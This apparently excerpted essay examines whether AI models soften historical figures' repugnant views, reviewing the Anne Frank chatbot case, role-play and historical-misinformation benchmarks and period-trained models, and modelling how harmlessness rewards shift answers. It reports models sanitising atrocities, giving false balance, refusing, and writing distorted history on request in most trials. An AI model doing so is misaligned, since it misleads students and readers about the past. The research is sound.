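The most disputed classroom case, in January 2025, involved a chatbot that impersonated Anne Frank, the Jewish diarist who died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp at 15. SchoolAI, a company in Utah, offered it to teachers. Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, tested the chatbot, and Wilkins's *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* quotes one of its replies to him: "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past." Schönemann called the chatbot disrespectful to Frank and her family and said it violated every premise of Holocaust education.

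SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) reproduces an Anne Frank chatbot's answer to the question "Who killed you?" The chatbot replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then suggested focusing on a better future. Frank did die of typhus, but a child could read the answer without learning that anyone was responsible for her death. Because Frank held no repugnant views, this is an example of a chatbot omitting a historical fact rather than softening a thinker's views.

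Wilkins thought the chatbot seemed trained to avoid blaming the Nazis. SchoolAI attributed the reply to its written instructions, which told the model to keep its answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of the lesson. The company reviewed those instructions and found nothing that would directly minimise historical events. Its explanation is plausible for the missing facts, because a short answer has to leave something out. It is less convincing for the rest of the reply, which included a hopeful moral but never used the word "Nazis". Outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from SchoolAI's lesson theme and how much from the underlying model's tendencies.

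SchoolAI then told the model to answer hard questions directly and to add notes on context even if that meant leaving the role. The revised answer gives the camp and date of Frank's death, mentions that her family was discovered and deported, and names the Nazi regime in a bracketed note. The note is a useful caveat and repairs the omission. The character then resumes, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." Frank wrote something similar in her diary, but she wrote it in hiding, before her arrest. The first-person part still fails the test of date because, after an account of her death, the sentence reads as her judgement on the camps, which she never recorded.

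#### Five models and one murder

Some variation comes from the choice of model. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes an exhibition in Vienna where visitors played a time-travel game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in 1936. Five language models took turns as narrator. They usually identified the killer correctly as Johann Nelböck, a former student, but they also invented people and portrayed the physicist Ernst Mach, who was already dead, as alive. In one game, ChatGPT stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on Nelböck. The researchers gave the transcript to Grok, xAI's model, and asked it to check the history. Grok attributed the murder to personal and psychological motives that were "not directly political", and Mistral's model raised similar doubts.

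Whether either version is softened depends on why Nelböck killed Schlick, and comparing models cannot establish his motive. The models also had different tasks, since ChatGPT was telling a story and the other two were criticising it. Still, the exercise shows that a student's impression of a political killing can depend on which assistant the school has bought.

### Fictional villains

The study most often relevant to this question replaces historical people with invented ones. For *Too Good to be Bad*, published in November 2025, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University built a test called Moral RolePlay. They took scenes from a large existing collection based on fiction and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character a set of traits and one of four moral levels:

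1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed but good characters, who mean well and may use questionable methods.
3. Egoists, who put their own interests first without being malevolent.
4. Villains, who set out to harm others, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon.

The final test had 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each level. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and let it continue the story. Other language models then listed every inconsistency between the performance and the profile, and graded each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

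S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the grades, Dₘ is the highest single grade, and T is the number of turns of dialogue. A ten-turn scene with two inconsistencies, graded 3 and 2, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7. The last term compensates longer scenes for offering more chances to go wrong.

Across all the models, the mean score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The pattern held whether the prompt said "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character, and letting models reason before answering did not remove it.

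The decline looks real on this measure, but it is modest. The 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains is little more than the penalty for one additional inconsistency of the mildest grade. It is also about equal to the bonus for four more turns of dialogue, so differences in scene length could affect the gap.

#### Does the study show an effect of safety training?

The researchers attributed the decline to safety training but did not vary that training. The finished models they compared came from different companies and also differ in size, training text and skill at fiction. The researchers' main evidence is that Anthropic's Claude models, which they describe as known for strong safety alignment, rank poorly at portraying villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18, but the two models below it were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which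 they do not claim are unusually cautious.

The size of each model's decline doesn't support the argument either. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.75 points between paragons and villains, Grok 4 Fast lost 0.72, Qwen3-Max lost 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.64. If strong safety training were the main cause, we would expect the Claude models to differ more from the others.

Negative traits drew a larger average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), as the researchers predicted, but individual traits did not all fit this pattern. Among villains, "loyal" drew a penalty of 3.74 and "cruel" only 3.33. Only 23 villains counted as loyal, which makes that figure unreliable, but the 110 loyal paragons also drew a larger penalty (3.43) than the cruel villains did. Safety training would not obviously make a model avoid portraying loyalty. Perhaps loyalty is hard to show in a short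 scene, or villains with a redeeming quality are harder to write. Each character had several traits, so the penalties cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Language models also judged the scenes, after another model had assigned the traits and moral levels. If the judging models share assumptions about how a villain behaves with the models playing the characters, they may miss some failures and report others that aren't there. A human reader might rank the same scenes differently.

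Even if these doubts were resolved, most of the failures the study describes are not softening. Its main example is a confrontation between two scheming rulers from a fantasy series. GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, wrote a battle of wits with calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats. Claude's villains were cruder but no less hostile. The study suggests that safety training may penalize deceptive language more than plain aggression. If that is right, a model playing a slaveholding philosopher might exaggerate him into a ranting bigot.

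Thinkers such as Aristotle and Kant also fit the four levels badly. Both argued sincerely that some human beings ranked below others, and neither set out to harm people. A model that cannot portray a liar convincingly may still be able to state a sincere argument for a terrible conclusion.

### Contested historical events

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* comes closer, because it tests statements about the real past. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 events from 45 countries and regions, almost all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The researchers paired each event with two short accounts, one that follows mainstream scholarship and one distorted version that a government or political movement has promoted. They asked models about each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post, making 5,500 prompts.

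Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The researchers ran the test twice, first with neutral prompts and then with prompts that asked for the distorted version.

| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral prompts | Non-factual answers when asked to distort |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
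| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The judges also sorted the non-factual answers into four groups. A fully revisionist answer states the distortion as fact. A sanitised answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A falsely balanced answer presents both accounts as equally good. An answer in the mildest group gives the main facts with some hedging or small errors.

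The models rarely endorsed the distortion outright, doing so in between 0.8 and 4.2 per cent of non-factual answers. Sanitised answers made up 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, 49.2 per cent of DeepSeek's and 44.3 per cent of Mistral's. Multiplying those shares by the rates in the table suggests that GPT-4.1-mini sanitised about 6 per cent of all its answers and Mistral about 14 per cent. Grok's most common failure was false balance. These models therefore regularly soften their accounts of atrocities, though they did not do so in most answers under neutral prompts.

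Format made a large difference. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages produced the fewest. A 280-character post has little room for unpleasant detail, and a commemorative speech encourages an uplifting tone. SchoolAI instructed its Anne Frank chatbot to be brief and keep to a theme, which combined similar pressures.

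#### How far the figures can be trusted

The overall rates depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge put the share of non-factual answers at 8.3 per cent and another at 28.2 per cent. The judges mostly agreed on the ranking of models, so the comparison between Grok and Mistral is more reliable than either model's exact rate. When five people annotated 30 of the answers, the judges' majority matched the human majority 86 per cent of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample was small. The three judges agreed less well on the four groups, with exact agreement of 59 per cent, so the share of sanitised answers is less certain than the overall rate. The researchers acknowledge that no professional historian helped write the reference accounts.

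A non-factual answer can also result from a lack of knowledge. In a museum label about the 1957 Soviet nuclear accident at Kyshtym, one model described a burst dam that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people. Since the invented disaster was so deadly, the error seems to reflect missing knowledge rather than softening. Mistral-7B, the smallest model in the test, made the most errors, which fits a lack of knowledge at least as well as excessive caution.

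The second column of results makes a general reluctance to write offensive history look even less likely. When a user asked for a distorted account, most models produced one in at least four cases out of five. Whatever they had learned about avoiding harm did not stop them from defending a government against true accusations of atrocity. An assistant that plays down a massacre on request is perhaps responding more to the user's wishes than to the history itself.

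The study is about events. An account of the Holocaust can omit the killings, but an account of Himmler's opinions can also give him the wrong reasons or make a firm belief sound hesitant. The study's four groups would not separate these errors. It also tested only medium-sized models, and larger ones may reproduce the historical record more accurately.

### Tests on named thinkers

No published study seems to have asked assistants what named philosophers or statesmen believed about slavery, race, women or massacre and then scored the answers against those people's own writings, though several come close.

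In a preliminary check for their role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues gave a Llama model written instructions to be a figure such as Darwin, then asked it open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated the answers from 0, for a generic assistant, to 100, for a reply deep in character. With instructions alone, the model identified itself as the right person every time, but its answers averaged only 59. Training on in-character answers raised the average to 87. An ordinary assistant asked to be Kant may therefore reliably give Kant's name but answer general questions partly as an assistant would. The ratings cover style as well as opinion, so a low score does not show that the model left out the figure's repugnant views.

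A leading model that softens Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery is unlikely to be doing so out of ignorance. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) presents two sets of principles written for an AI system, one based on Aristotle's ethics and the other on his account of the natural slave. With all labels removed, Claude Opus 4.6 rated how well each set reflected natural slavery as *Politics* describes it. It gave the slave-based set 9 out of 10 and the other set 1 in all ten repetitions. The model could therefore recognise the doctrine in unlabelled text, but this check did not test whether it would state the doctrine plainly to a student.

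Developers can also write the softening into their prompts. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a paper on controlling the output of language models, includes a prompt for simulating Abraham Lincoln, with a sample answer in which he declares himself "steadfast in my commitment to justice and equality" throughout his presidency. The sample question already assumes that commitment. Lincoln opposed slavery, but at Charleston, Illinois, in 1858 he denied that he favoured the social and political equality of the races, and his views on black citizenship were still changing when he died. A chatbot that imitates the sample answer will tend to present only the later, more attractive part of that record, however its underlying model was trained.

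Research on how well models imitate writers from the past has mostly not studied specific individuals. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer like a writer from a given time and place, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and explicitly excludes named people. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that reliable simulation of historical perspectives may require models trained from the start on prose from the period.

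The evidence is stronger for impersonation than for attributed report. Products have clearly given historical figures regrets and beliefs they never had, and there is reason to expect this to continue wherever they are prompted to give short, pleasant answers. Attributed report is much less tested. Almost every notorious example came from a chatbot speaking in the first person, while a plain question such as "What did Aristotle think of slavery?" is closer to the textbook and fact-check formats in which models did best. The apology a chatbot gave as Himmler therefore doesn't show that a current assistant will misreport Aristotle, though it still might.

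A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask several assistants about the same thinkers many times, in the third person and in character, with and without a length limit. Scholars could then apply the five tests of fidelity to the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. The questions would need to cover strange but harmless views too, such as Aristotle's belief that the heart is the seat of sensation. If assistants misstated those as often as they misstated his defence of slavery, the problem would be their general knowledge of Aristotle.

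## How could harmlessness training change a figure's views, and is it the cause?

Harmlessness training can make an assistant soften a thinker's views even if nobody intends it and the training text contains no false sentences. The training changes how often the model gives each answer it could already give. But other parts of an AI product can also soften them, and no published experiment seems to have varied harmlessness training alone while measuring how faithfully a model reports a historical thinker's beliefs.

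### How a reward changes the mix of answers

Suppose a model has finished pretraining and learned to answer questions. If a tester asks it many times what Aristotle thought of slavery, it gives some faithful answers, some softened ones and some refusals. The developer then trains it against a reward model, which scores each answer. A model that maximised the score alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then aims for the highest value of

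average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, where p₀ and p are an answer's probabilities before and after training. The number β sets how heavily drift counts.

At the best possible point, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that reward − β ln(p/p₀) must come out the same for every answer. Solving for p gives

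p = p₀ × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's starting probability therefore still counts, and the reward multiplies it up or down. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula gives the direction of the change.

The numbers in this example are invented. The raters mark down the faithful answer because some of its sentences sound like a defence of slavery. They also mark down refusals for being unhelpful, but by half as much, and they don't mark down the softened answer.

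| Answer | Before training | Reward/β | exp(reward/β) | Product | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.6 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 19% |
| Softened | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 72% |
| Refusal | 0.1 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.418, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The faithful answer was the most common before training but makes up only about one in five answers after it. A smaller penalty for drift makes the shift larger. If β were half as big, the softened answer would reach 92 per cent.

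Harmlessness training makes softened answers more common rather than editing faithful ones. A softened answer may well resemble something a commentator once wrote in good faith. This can happen even if the raters never saw a question about Aristotle. A reward model that has learned to give low scores to present-day racist posts may also give a low score to a report of a racist philosopher's arguments, because the two contain similar sentences.

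The starting probabilities matter as much as the rewards. If the model starts out giving the faithful answer 89 per cent of the time, refusing 10 per cent and giving the softened answer 1 per cent, the same rewards raise the softened answer to only 6 per cent. Refusals rise to 22 per cent, and the faithful answer remains the most common at 72 per cent. Harmlessness training can therefore make a softened answer common only if the model was already fairly likely to give it.

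### Why discouraging refusals can increase softening

If the raters in the first example stop penalising refusals, the trained model gives 17 per cent faithful answers, 62 per cent softened answers and 21 per cent refusals. Restoring the penalty cuts refusals by 12 percentage points, of which more than nine go to softened answers and fewer than three to faithful ones.

The split follows from the formula. The odds of a faithful answer against a softened one are the starting odds, 2 to 1, multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.27 to 1. The reward for refusing isn't part of that calculation, so changing it cannot improve those odds. A developer who wants fewer softened answers has to change the reward for accuracy, as shown in the table, where "inaccuracy" means a deduction of 2 from the softened answer.

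| What the raters penalise | Faithful | Softened | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| Offensiveness and refusal | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| Offensiveness, refusal and inaccuracy | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Refusal and inaccuracy | 89% | 6% | 5% |

When raters penalise both offensiveness and inaccuracy, refusals become more common again, because an accurate account of the view and a softened one both lose marks. Raters produce the best result when they check the answer against Aristotle's *Politics* and do not treat a view attributed to him as the assistant's own opinion.

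This example has some practical importance because OpenAI's 2025 work on safe completions uses a reward of helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grader gives the faithful account 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.45. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. A softened account that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.7, the highest reward of the three.

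A different grader would reverse the result. If the grader checks the text and cuts the softened account's helpfulness to 0.3, the faithful account wins by 0.45 to 0.3. If the grader recognises an attributed report as safe, the faithful account scores 0.9 and wins. A safe completion can also leave out details without softening the view. For example, "Aristotle defended slavery in the first book of the *Politics*, and I'll leave out the details of his argument" is accurate and open about the omission. The risk comes from graders who cannot tell such an answer from a softened, inaccurate one.

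### Other causes of the same answer

An output filter can change what users see without changing the model. If a filter blocks every faithful answer in the invented example and the app retries until an answer passes, users will see 75 per cent softened answers and 25 per cent refusals. The Historical Figures filter could have skewed that app's output similarly. A tester who can query the model without the filter can detect this, but an ordinary user cannot.

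The company's system prompt may also include instructions to keep replies brief, cheerful or inoffensive. A tester can check for this by running the same model without those instructions, if the developer allows it.

Pretraining text is harder to rule out as a cause. A model's training text contains Aristotle's *Politics*, probably in several translations, but also many lesson plans, encyclopedia entries and essays about Aristotle by modern writers. Some of these excuse his repugnant views or pass over them quickly, and a model that has learned from them may give a softened answer before any harmlessness training begins. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, describe a related problem with knowledge of later events. They argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot un-know the Second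 World War. Modern commentary can also lead a model to exaggerate, because plenty of it denounces historical figures more strongly than the record supports.

An assistant speaking as Kant may also keep some of the considerate, balanced and encouraging manner that developers train into it. Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model fits this explanation, since it gave the right name every time but answered general questions only partly in character. Harmlessness training contributes to this manner, but so does helpfulness training, which rewards politeness and clear summaries.

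Researchers often cannot say which stage of training produced a model's moral habit. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) examined how models respond when users announce their plans, and found that the models praise some life choices and not others. The paper presumed that the praise comes mostly from training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it left the question open and added that the pretraining text probably influences the habit as well.

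These causes can also work together. Modern commentary may supply the softened answer, harmlessness training may make it more common, and an instruction in the system prompt to be brief may remove any remaining qualification. If removing any one of these causes would have prevented the result, it may be a mistake to single out one as *the* cause.

### Does preference training stop models from voicing a view?

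Evidence from an earlier generation of models counts against a simple objection to harmlessness training, that it makes models unable to speak for people whose opinions the raters dislike. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave models personas that combined a demographic label with an opinion from Pew Research Center surveys, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Each model wrote statements that such a person would make. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and the researchers defined a model's steerability as the share of its statements that supported the assigned opinion. On 1,200 statements, GPT-4's judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

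Six of the seven models descended from Meta's Llama 2, but their developers had trained them in different ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, gave an average steerability of 81.1 per cent.
- Direct preference optimisation, which learns from raters' choices without a separate reward model, gave 87.8 per cent.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback gave 90.3 per cent.

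These figures rose, whereas they should have fallen if preference training simply suppressed unwelcome opinions. The researchers attribute the rise to better instruction-following. However, models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback improved more on opinions associated with liberals and women than on those associated with conservatives and men. Rewarding some opinions more than others could produce that pattern while still raising steerability overall.

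Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models on different data from the other four models, the Tülu 2 family, so the gap between 81.1 and 90.3 reflects both the method and the data. Comparisons within the Tülu family are cleaner. On political personas whose label and opinion clashed, direct preference optimisation raised steerability from 75.6 to 81.5 per cent in the larger model and from 63.8 to 69.5 per cent in the smaller one. But this was general preference training, without a special focus on avoiding harm.

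The scoring would also miss most softening. A lukewarm statement counts as a full success if it leans towards the assigned opinion, so a model that turned "slavery is just and good for the slave" into "slavery may have had its place" would still pass. The opinions were also ones that many living Americans hold. One of the bleaker examples, that black people are not at all likely to gain equal rights with whites, is a prediction about society rather than a defence of racial hierarchy. The study is therefore evidence against a general inability to voice other people's opinions, but much weaker evidence about how models state repugnant ones.

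In the same study, the models' own answers to the survey questions barely predicted which opinions they could voice. They were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen themselves only 51.5 per cent of the time, about what chance would predict. This makes it less likely that an assistant's own opinions regularly override the role it is playing, though its tone still might.

The models were also 9.7 per cent less steerable towards personas whose two parts clashed, and they sometimes gave the opinion typical of the demographic group even though the prompt told them to take the other side. Kant presents a similar difficulty, because readers know him as the philosopher of universal human dignity, and his ranking of races conflicts with that reputation. A model could drop the ranking for that reason, even if no one had trained it to avoid racist text. Liu and colleagues did not test historical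 figures, but if their result extends to them, it would explain substitution without any harmlessness training.

### Anachronism in prompted models

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tested whether prompting can make a modern model write in the style of a past period. The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a separate model, which they had trained to estimate when a text was published, to date both GPT-4o's output and genuine passages. They compared the two sets of estimates on a measure where 0 means an exact match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model the team had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

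GPT-4o had been through both modern pretraining and harmlessness training, so the result alone cannot show which was responsible. The topics in a second experiment give some guidance. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, including an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, a disease that writers at the time often blamed on a fungus, and a 1913 description of a brilliantly coloured sunrise on the moon. There is no obvious reason for harmlessness training to interfere with either. Other passages described foreign places and included racial generalisations, which the training might well discourage. The published scores combine both kinds of passage, but errors on beriberi or the moon would point to what the model learned in pretraining.

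Further training on about 200 period passages, which cost $29.50, raised the share of GPT-4o mini's answers that expert readers judged plausible for 1914 from 48 to 80 per cent. When shown four unlabelled answers, experts still chose the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the retrained model's answer. But if so little training can change a model's answers this much, its modern manner is a strong tendency that training can reduce.

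The assistant's ordinary character also showed in the answers. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of them contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914". No writer in 1914 would have written that; it comes from an assistant explaining its limits while supposedly in a role.

The expert readers also had trouble judging attitudes. The researchers report that many verdicts depended on questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" The experts agreed with each other only moderately. A test of a named thinker avoids part of this problem, because the judges can compare an answer with what the thinker wrote.

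### A benchmark for period answers

*Chronologic*, released in September 2026 by some of the same researchers, covers much newer models. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The hardest require a short passage, such as what a Quaker magazine in the United States might have printed about the treatment of Native Americans in the 1860s. Language models score each attempt by comparing it with genuine passages and with wrong answers of varying quality. The researchers set the scale so that genuine passages average 90.

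OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0 on these writing tasks, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 44.0. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. All four are commercial assistants with safety training, so that training has not prevented large improvements in period writing. It could still make their writing worse on a few subjects, and an average over so many topics would not reveal that.

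The remaining faults also differ from what a simple story about harmlessness training would predict. The researchers observed that leading models "overplay and caricature" the features of old prose that depart from present-day norms. The models fill dialogue with needless "thees" and "thous" and make women exaggeratedly pious. The crude villains in the Moral RolePlay study are exaggerated too. The researchers drew their observation from reading the answers, without counting how often it happened, and piety isn't a repugnant view. Still, the observation is a reason to doubt that modern models always err on the mild side.

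The models could often recognise their own failures. When the researchers asked each model to choose between its own low-scoring answers and the genuine passages, it chose the genuine passage between 71 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Training could explain this gap between recognising and writing a good answer if it had made the accurate answer less likely without removing the knowledge behind it. The gap could also arise because period prose is easier to judge than to write, which seems the more natural explanation, since the test covers subjects as varied as theology and table manners.

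#### A comparison without harmlessness training

*Chronologic* also scored talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1931, and a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Both were base models, which have only been pretrained, so neither had gone through harmlessness training. The researchers measured how often each model gave a genuine period answer a higher probability than any of the wrong answers.

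| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Period writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, pretraining only | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| talkie, after conversational tuning | 37.4% | 23.8% |
| Web-trained twin, pretraining only | 18.2% | 13.6% |

Modern pretraining text alone cut the scores roughly in half. Conversational tuning, which used a present-day AI model as a judge, lowered talkie's scores by only one or two points. This is the best-controlled evidence available on the rival causes, and it suggests that pretraining text affects period fidelity more than conversational tuning does.

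The comparison doesn't test harmlessness training, because talkie's makers were tuning it to follow instructions. Style also strongly affects these figures. In a long answer, old-fashioned phrasing can determine which version a model assigns a higher probability, whatever opinion the passage expresses. A web-trained model could therefore fail on wording alone, even if it could state exactly what a Victorian writer thought about empire.

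When the models wrote their own answers, the order reversed. On the same writing tasks, talkie scored 32.9 after conversational tuning and 12.6 before it, far below GPT-5.6. Part of the gap arises because talkie is a small model that follows complicated instructions poorly. The judges were also modern assistants, from Anthropic's Claude family, and might favour milder answers. However, they usually saw a genuine passage, and six human readers ranked pairs of answers as a check.

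### Models trained only on old texts

A period-text model seems to avoid the whole problem, because it has no modern commentary to repeat and its developers need not give it harmlessness training. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) make the strongest claim for this approach in *TIMECAPSULE*. They trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and describe modern safety filters as "a form of historical revisionism". They argue that a model that refuses to generate racist or imperialist text is useless for studying the history of racism and empire.

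Their model reproduces the prejudices of its sources, so a model without safety training can state such views. This doesn't show that safety training stops other models from doing so, because a modern assistant also differs from theirs in size and in almost all of its training data.

#### How developers build them

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They used no text published after 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. They also built a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms.

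It is difficult to keep all later knowledge out of the training text, because an old book may have a modern introduction or a catalogue may give the wrong date. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released version has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Scanning errors are a separate problem. The team's test models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from text that people had transcribed.

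*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of that text comes from books in Harvard's library. The team traced a leaked reference to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series catalogued under the year it began.

A team in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich and colleagues report that both the pretraining and the later tuning use only texts from before each model's cutoff. They say that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably, but their essay gives no figures for this.

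#### How modern values can return

In a test by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base version correctly described and dated only 2.9 per cent of events from before its cutoff, compared with 34.5 per cent for the conversational version. Developers who want a usable period model therefore have to teach it to converse, but there are no chatbot conversations from 1930 to train it on.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing. They then applied direct preference optimisation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

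Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as the formula above, with the judge's choices supplying the reward. If Claude, as the judge, tends to rate a tempered answer about race or women as better written or more responsive, talkie will give tempered answers more often, even though all its pretraining texts date from before 1931. The makers concede that feedback from a modern AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". They give the example of a smaller version that spoke in lists, like a web article, after this training. They don't report whether its opinions changed as well as its format. They hope to use period models as the judges in future.

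The TypewriterLM team kept tighter control of the wording. Each answer in its tuning data could contain only words from a particular period passage and a short list of common words such as "the", so an answer could use the word "prejudice" only if the passage did. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and human reviewers checked them. The team then trained its own 1913 model to write questions for almost 288,000 more.

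Modern values could still enter through the selection of examples. A present-day language model ranked the candidates and kept those it judged good. If it passed over the more repugnant passages, the tuned model would learn a milder version of 1913 without seeing any modern text. It is unknown whether this happened, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values are difficult to detect, because a tester has to draw out particular answers and judge them. They also plan to add guardrails against harmful output to future releases. Depending on how they build them, those guardrails could bring back the modern influence that a period-text model was supposed to avoid.

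#### Why a period's voice is not a thinker's

Even a model trained only on text from the period would have trouble reproducing Kant's views, because it would learn from thousands of writers who disagreed. A model trained on German books and journals of the 1780s would learn from both Kant's essays on race and Georg Forster's attack on them. A position halfway between the two would match neither man's, and the most common opinion of the decade might not be Kant's either.

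For Aristotle, the approach mostly replaces one set of later commentators with another. TypewriterLM's training text is in English, begins in 1700 and dates mostly from the nineteenth century, so anything it contains by or about Aristotle comes from translators and scholars working more than two thousand years after his death. They had their own reasons to defend him, excuse him or cite him in support of their own views, particularly while slavery was legal.

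Training a model further on one thinker's books would make it more like that person, but even a prolific writer leaves little text compared with the rest of a model's training data. Aristotle's surviving works total roughly a million words. A model can learn phrases and doctrines from them, but most of its general assumptions would still come from its earlier training.

Old texts also don't represent their period evenly. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's warning that such models are never neutral reconstructions, because they depend on which documents survived, which ones libraries scanned and which languages dominate. Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted five masculine pronouns for every feminine one in their Victorian collection. This unevenness matters less for a famous philosopher whose books were widely kept, but it affects what the model treats as normal on subjects his books don't cover.

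For questions about a named thinker's own doctrine, giving a capable modern model the relevant pages may therefore work better than training a new model on texts from his century. Such a model is more useful for judging how unusual his opinion was.

### The missing test

Harmlessness training is still a plausible cause of softening, but the evidence so far points at least as strongly to modern pretraining text. Researchers can separate the two by asking one model about the same thinker before and after harmlessness training.

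The researchers would start with a model that has learned to answer questions but has had no preference training. They would then train a "helpful-only" copy on comparisons about clarity and usefulness, and a "harmless" copy on those comparisons plus others that penalise hateful or dangerous text. All three versions would answer without a system prompt or an output filter. Each suspected cause would produce a different pattern of results for the thinker's repugnant claims.

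| Main cause of softening | Starting model | Helpful-only copy | Harmless copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training | Little | Little | Much |
| Modern commentary in pretraining | Much | Much | Much |
| The assistant's general manner | Little | Much | Much |
| System prompt or output filter | Little | Little | Little |

The researchers would again compare repugnant claims, such as Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature, with innocuous ones, such as his belief that eels have no parents. They would need to match the two groups for difficulty, for instance by choosing claims that the starting model reports equally well. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy on slavery might only mean that the argument about slavery is harder to summarise.

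Comparing four averages would then isolate the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the helpful-only copy answers faithfully 80 per cent of the time on repugnant claims and 82 per cent on innocuous ones, while the harmless copy does so 60 and 80 per cent of the time. The harmless copy's fidelity is 20 percentage points lower on repugnant claims and 2 points lower on innocuous ones. The 2-point drop is a general effect of the extra training, so the remaining 18 points are specific to repugnant content.

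Scorers should record refusal, softening, substitution and exaggeration separately, because a single accuracy score would hide a shift from one to another.

With access to the models' probabilities, the researchers could also measure the hidden reward directly. They would write one faithful and one softened answer, then record how likely each copy is to produce them. If the formula holds, the change in the faithful answer's log probability minus the change in the softened answer's equals the difference between their rewards, divided by β. In the first invented example, the faithful answer's log probability falls by 1.13 and the softened answer's rises by 0.87, so the result is −2, the difference the raters had built in. A result close to zero would mean that harmlessness training had not favoured the softened answer over the faithful one.

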